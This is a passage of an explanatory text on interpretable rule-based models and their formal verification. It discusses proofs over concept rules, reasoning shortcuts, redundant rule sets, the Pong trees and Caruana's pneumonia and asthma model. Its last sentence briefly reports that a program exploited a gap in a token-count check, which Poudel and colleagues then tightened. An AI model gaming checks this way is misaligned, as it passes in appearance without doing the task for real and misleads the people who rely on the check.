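Suppose the rulebook for recognising apples has two rules. Rule 1 requires the object to be round, and rule 2 requires it to be round and not blue. Let s₁ and s₂ mean that the network has selected rule 1 or rule 2, and let y mean that the system answers "apple". Exactly one of s₁ and s₂ is true, and

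y ⇔ (s₁ ∧ round) ∨ (s₂ ∧ round ∧ ¬blue)

The sign ⇔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A developer can now check two requirements:

- Every object that the system calls an apple is round. If "round" is false, both parts of the formula are false, so y is false too. The requirement holds whichever rule the network selects.
- The system never calls a blue object an apple. The solver finds a counterexample, in which the object is round and blue and the network selects rule 1.

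The developer can fix the second problem by adding "not blue" to rule 1. Nobody needs to understand how the network selects rules, because the proof covers every selection it could make.

The proof assumes that each concept matches its name. It shows only that the system never answers "apple" when its score for "blue" counts as true. If the concept network fails to recognise 3% of blue objects as blue, the system could still classify all of those objects as apples. If the network has learned a reasoning shortcut, "blue" may not refer to blue objects at all.

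The method can also leave most of the decision to the unreadable network that selects the rules. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough to reproduce any yes-or-no classifier, whatever the concepts are. One is always true, one requires every concept to be present, and one requires every concept to be absent. The network can always produce either answer by selecting a rule that succeeds or one that fails. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the vocabulary contains the right concepts. A formal check would reveal the always-true rule, since it allows the answer "apple" for any object. To make the rules more informative, Debot and colleagues train them to resemble the concepts found in the cases they apply to.

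A proof also depends on the constraints the developer gives the solver about the world. In one example by Siala and colleagues, the constraint is that everyone 18 or older has a salary and no one younger does. This is harmless as an illustration, but a lender who relied on it would never check the rules for unemployed adults or 16-year-olds with jobs. Leaving out a true constraint is safer than including a false one, because the solver may then report a problem that could never occur, but it won't miss a real one.

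### Different rules that fit equally well

A learned rule set is often only one of several that would give the same results. Suppose a lender has one rule that refuses people without a job and another that refuses people without a wage, and that the people with jobs are exactly the people with wages. Either rule can be removed, but not both. Siala and colleagues point out that the order in which software removes redundant rules can therefore change the final rule set. Depending on which rule remained, a reader would conclude that the lender cares about jobs or about wages.

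Data can produce the same ambiguity. In ordinary Pong, a tree can play well by following either the ball or the opponent's paddle. A researcher who happened to learn the tree that follows the ball would see no problem with it and might wrongly conclude that deep agents also follow the ball.

This matters more when people use rules to learn about the world or another model than when the rules are the deployed model, because an auditor of deployed rules needs to know only what those rules do. One remedy is to learn several rule sets and look for cases where they decide differently, such as a stationary opponent in Pong. If no such case can arise, the choice of rule set doesn't affect the decisions, though it can still affect what readers believe about them.

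### Correlations that readers take for causes

Caruana and colleagues warn that people who can read a model may mistake its correlations for causes. Their graph for age has a small jump in risk at 67, which they suggest might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. Another jump at 86 could mean that doctors treat the oldest patients differently, or it could be an error in the model. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right. A graph can also change when developers add or remove another feature and retrain the model. For instance, if they removed asthma, the model might assign part of its apparent benefit to wheezing. Editing only the asthma graph avoids this, but someone then has to choose the new value without data to support it.

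Some users may need only a correlation. Slides by Caruana (2022) describe the original pneumonia model as correct for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthma patients do die less often under that care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without it, so a rule that links asthma to fewer deaths is dangerous for that purpose. A reviewer cannot judge the rule without knowing what it will be used for.

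### Errors that reviewers do not recognise

The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted something every doctor knows. Readers of the Pong tree likewise knew that a player should follow the ball. In a subject where people have no such expectations, they may not be able to tell a false rule from a discovery.

Reviewers can also judge only what they can see in the model, and in the 1990s there was no rule about chest pain for the doctors to object to. Drawing a graph for every feature solves this problem when there are 46 features, but not when there are thousands.

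People still need this knowledge when they use formal checks, because someone has to state the requirement. Poudel and colleagues, for instance, tightened their check on the number of tokens only after a program had exploited a gap in it.
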